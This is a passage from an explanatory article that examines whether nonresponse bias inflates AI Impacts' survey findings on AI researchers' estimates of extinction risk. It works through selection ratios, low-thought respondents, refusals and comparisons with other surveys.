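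Lilly had also suspected bias because many AI researchers did not seem very concerned about the risks. Grace asked where this impression came from and why it would be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the level of concern among the professor's friends and colleagues. A professor's friends and colleagues are not a random sample of researchers, so this evidence has a selection problem too. Christiano's impression of academic opinion was broadly consistent with the survey.

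Even moderate selection matters for the popular claim about "half of AI researchers". If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, "half" would become "nearly two in five", and if they were twice as likely, it would become "about a third". But they would have to be more than 8 times as likely to respond to bring the 48% down to 10%, so it is very hard to make worried researchers a tiny minority through selection alone.

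The median of 5% is more sensitive to nonresponse bias. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If people who would give at least 5% were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would give less (0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37), only half of all researchers would give that much, and any larger ratio would put the true median below 5%. Christiano thought a ratio of this size was plausible. How far the median would fall depends on how many people gave answers just below 5%.

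Christiano also pointed out that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons between questions or over time. This is true if the same kinds of people respond each time, but the selection ratio can change. If the ratio had fallen from 2 in 2022 to 1.3 in 2023, that alone would explain the drop from 48% to 38%.

### Proposed remedies

Joshua Blake, another commenter, wanted AI Impacts to try weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. For example, each industry respondent might count about 1.6 times as much as an academic. Blake expected weighting to change little except the spread of answers, which would widen because women were more uncertain and less likely to respond. Weighting can't correct for bias if opinions affected who replied within each group. If the industry researchers who replied were unusually worried, counting them more heavily would give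 their views more influence.

Lilly's proposal to pay a smaller random sample $100 each is more promising, despite Grace's discouraging experience with that amount. Lilly estimated that if 30% of 4,000 people responded, the payments would total $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that AI Impacts paid participants in 2023. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid survey could be a good way to measure nonresponse bias.

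A survey could be much smaller than 4,000 people if the surveyors put more effort into reaching each person. Suppose they chose 500 researchers at random and persuaded 60% to reply by offering higher pay, phoning them and having colleagues ask them to take part. The 300 answers would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If around 48% of these respondents were also worried, it would be hard to argue that selection effects were large. If only 30% were, the main survey would clearly have overestimated the share of researchers who are worried.

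AI Impacts could also repeat the 2019 test with more people. Some of the 738 people who answered in 2022 must also have received invitations in 2023. If AI Impacts can still link the two sets of records, it could check whether those who had assigned a probability of at least 10% to the "extremely bad" outcome were more likely to reply in 2023.

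## 2025 to 2026: AI Impacts' fuller reply and the evidence of other surveys

Grace published the AI Impacts FAQ, her most detailed reply to the critics, on 31 October 2025. Most of it concerns the 2023 ESPAI. Her best argument compares groups of respondents with each other, not respondents with non-respondents. Respondents who had hardly thought about advanced AI's effects on society had little reason to take the survey out of concern about those effects, yet their median answer was the same as everyone else's.

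### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The five answers ran from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in it. Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% had thought that much about when human-level AI might arrive.

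Grace treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on reducing extinction risk. She accepts that these people are probably more likely to respond, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received invitations. But there are too few of them to change the results much. If all of the 10.3% gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 38% to 31%. The share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%, so the median would still be 5%.

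The 10.3% does not show how strong the selection was, because the equivalent figure for non-respondents is unknown. If 5% of all researchers have a particular interest in the subject, those researchers were about twice as likely to respond as the rest. People with a milder interest could also be overrepresented.

Grace therefore also left out everyone who had thought about the subject even moderately. Among those who said they had thought about it "a little" or "very little", AI Impacts found a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as for the whole sample. Grace argues that people who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. They are also less likely to know the earlier surveys, and so less likely to guess what a vague invitation is about.

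This is stronger evidence than a demographic comparison, because prior thought is much closer to the suspected motive for responding than age or workplace is. If worried researchers respond because they are interested in AI risk, then among researchers without that interest, the worried and unworried should respond at similar rates, and the median of those who respond should be about right for that group.

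The argument also works without knowing how overrepresented interested researchers are. At least half of the low-thought respondents gave 5% or more, and Grace reports that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If at least half of every group gives 5% or more, so does at least half of any mixture of the groups, so reweighting them to match the whole field can't bring the median below 5%. The field's true median could still be lower if, within the groups, researchers with higher estimates were more likely to respond.

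### Why this does not rescue "half give 10%"

The same evidence gives less support to the headline claim that half of respondents gave 10% or more. If the median among low-thought respondents is 5%, then fewer than half of them did so, and they are the group least open to the charge of selection bias.

How far short is unclear. In the appendix to their journal paper, Grace and colleagues report that 34% of people who had thought little about the subject gave more than 10%, against 71% of those who had thought a lot about it. But they also report medians of 5%, and a group in which 71% of people gave more than 10% must have a median above 10%. The two sets of figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers. Grace's phrase "similar and somewhat higher" fits the medians better than a gap of 37 points. The 34% is compatible with a median of 5%, but neither percentage is safe to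 rely on until someone recalculates it. The anonymised data are public, and in December 2024 AI Impacts published Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with open-source code.

The figures for the whole 2023 sample are clearer. Each respondent received the "extremely bad" question and one of three extinction questions. The third extinction question was new and covered only the next 100 years.

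| Question in the 2023 ESPAI | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In one place the paper describes the last three percentages as "greater than 10%". That must be a slip for "at least 10%", because if 51% of people had given more than 10% to the question about control, its median would be above 10%.)

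The question about control, one of the two sources of the "half of AI researchers" claim, therefore produced about the same result in 2023 as in 2022, with four times as many answers. This answers the complaint that the statistic rests on 81 people, but not the complaint about who responds. The share also varies by up to 13 points depending on the question, which is more than correcting for a selection ratio of 1.5 would lower the 2022 headline figure.

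### Little thought is not the same as no motive

Researchers who have rarely thought about smarter-than-human machines can still be uneasy about them. AI Impacts sent the 2023 survey in October, after several months of open letters and headlines about extinction, and the worry some of these researchers picked up from the coverage may have led them to open an email about "the future of AI progress". Others may have thought little about the subject because it seemed silly, and ignored the email for the same reason. In both cases, among researchers who had thought little about the subject, those who responded would be more worried than those who didn't. This effect is probably weaker than selection among enthusiasts, but its size is unknown.

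These respondents are also, by their own account, among the least informed. Their answers are good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. Some people may have typed 5% to mean "very unlikely".

Some experimental evidence supports that worry. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of the other graduates.

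Grace replies that anyone rounding a minuscule probability to a whole number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been observed only once, and that if more thought led people to much lower numbers, the respondents who had thought most should have given lower answers than the rest. They did not. Her first point is persuasive about people who were trying to be precise, but less so about people giving a quick impression. Her last point is weakened because the people who had thought most are also the most likely to have chosen the survey for its subject. This is a problem with how people express probabilities, so it would remain even if everyone responded.

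### Researchers who refuse because of their views

Grace knows of a few researchers who, like Dietterich, declined the survey because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to quickly explain why they did not want to take the survey. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands did so. Two of them said they declined because they expected such research to help people argue for slowing AI down, or to draw attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

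Grace writes that refusals of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents. She thinks this is unlikely, and that the effect would be small even then. The calculated effect is indeed small. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents would have been 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of these people would have given the "extremely bad" outcome a probability below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%. The same assumptions would lower the 2022 headline figure from 48% to 44%.

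But two out of 12 is closer to 17%. At that rate the 2023 share would fall to 33%. The share giving at least 5%, if all the refusers are counted as below that too, would fall from 57.8% to just under 50%, which would put the median slightly below 5%. But 12 people are far too few for this to mean much. Even if they were a random sample of non-respondents, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and they were not, since they had clicked on a link in an email about a survey they did not want to take. Grace also points out that the other reasons are hard to interpret, since someone who says they have no time might have found some if they were more concerned.

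She also points to how few people dropped out in 2023, arguing that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, others with the same dislike should have quit on reaching those questions. This is somewhat reassuring, but quitting a survey is a different decision from declining to start one. Someone near the end has $50 to look forward to and has already put in time that someone deleting an invitation has not.

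### What repeating the survey can and can't show

Grace also points to the consistency of the results. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, and the same in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, which reduced the proportion of people who might have seen the survey before. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

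This is good evidence against one particular explanation, that AI Impacts' reputation attracts worried researchers. If it did, the bias should have grown as the organisation became better known, and the new venues should have given milder answers. The 2024 survey provides a further hint that few people respond because they know the organisers. Four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments, and two of those said they were familiar with her. (That is a minimum, since people who recognised her had no particular reason to say so.)

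Consistent results across years are not evidence against a bias that every survey shares. Suppose that worried researchers were always 1.5 times as likely to respond because they enjoy questions about the future of AI. Every survey would then overstate the worry by a similar amount, and the results would agree just as well as if there were no bias. A comparison between surveys could expose the bias only if a change in method altered who responds, for example by greatly raising the response rate. The ESPAI response rates of 21%, 17% and 15% are too close together to expose it.

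The 2024 survey may have had a considerably lower response rate. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the results, describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 ESPAI had 2,778 respondents. If the "tens of thousands" of non-respondents Grace mentions were at least 20,000 people, the response rate was at most about 7%, half that of 2023. Such a fall would allow a larger selection ratio. It would also make a comparison with 2023 more useful than the earlier comparisons, though a change in the answers could still reflect a change in opinion rather than in who responded.

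### Surveys by other teams

Surveys with different organisers and invitations may not have the same biases as AI Impacts' survey. One example is the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found a median of 2%. Grace and colleagues list several more.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences. They heard from 327 of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This only weakly supports the similar figure of 38% in the 2023 ESPAI, because the response rate was much lower and the questions are quite different. Someone can call an event plausible while giving it a 2% chance, and a nuclear war need not cause extinction.

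Karger and colleagues asked a small group of AI experts for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 10%. That interval includes the ESPAI median of 5%, but it also includes 1%.

In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the polling firm Generation Lab, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. This seems to conflict with AI Impacts' results, but most of the professors could be optimistic and still agree with AI Impacts' respondents about the risk. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

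The largest of these surveys is by O'Donovan and colleagues. According to AI Impacts, it had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, which makes about 4,250, but a response rate of only 4%. Grace also objects that the team chose whom to survey in a way that was not transparent, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and do not seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. These are reasonable grounds for trusting the ESPAI more, but they don't show that its 15% response rate is enough.

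Comparisons between surveys also depend on whether each survey asks for a probability of extinction or leaves researchers to raise the subject themselves. A researcher who would give extinction a 5% chance if asked may never mention it when asked an open question about AI's risks, because other harms seem more certain or closer. When AI Impacts asked 1,345 people in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Grace says that, anecdotally, AI researchers often seem more worried about problems other than extinction. If few researchers raised extinction unprompted in another survey, that alone would not show that the ESPAI's respondents were unrepresentative.
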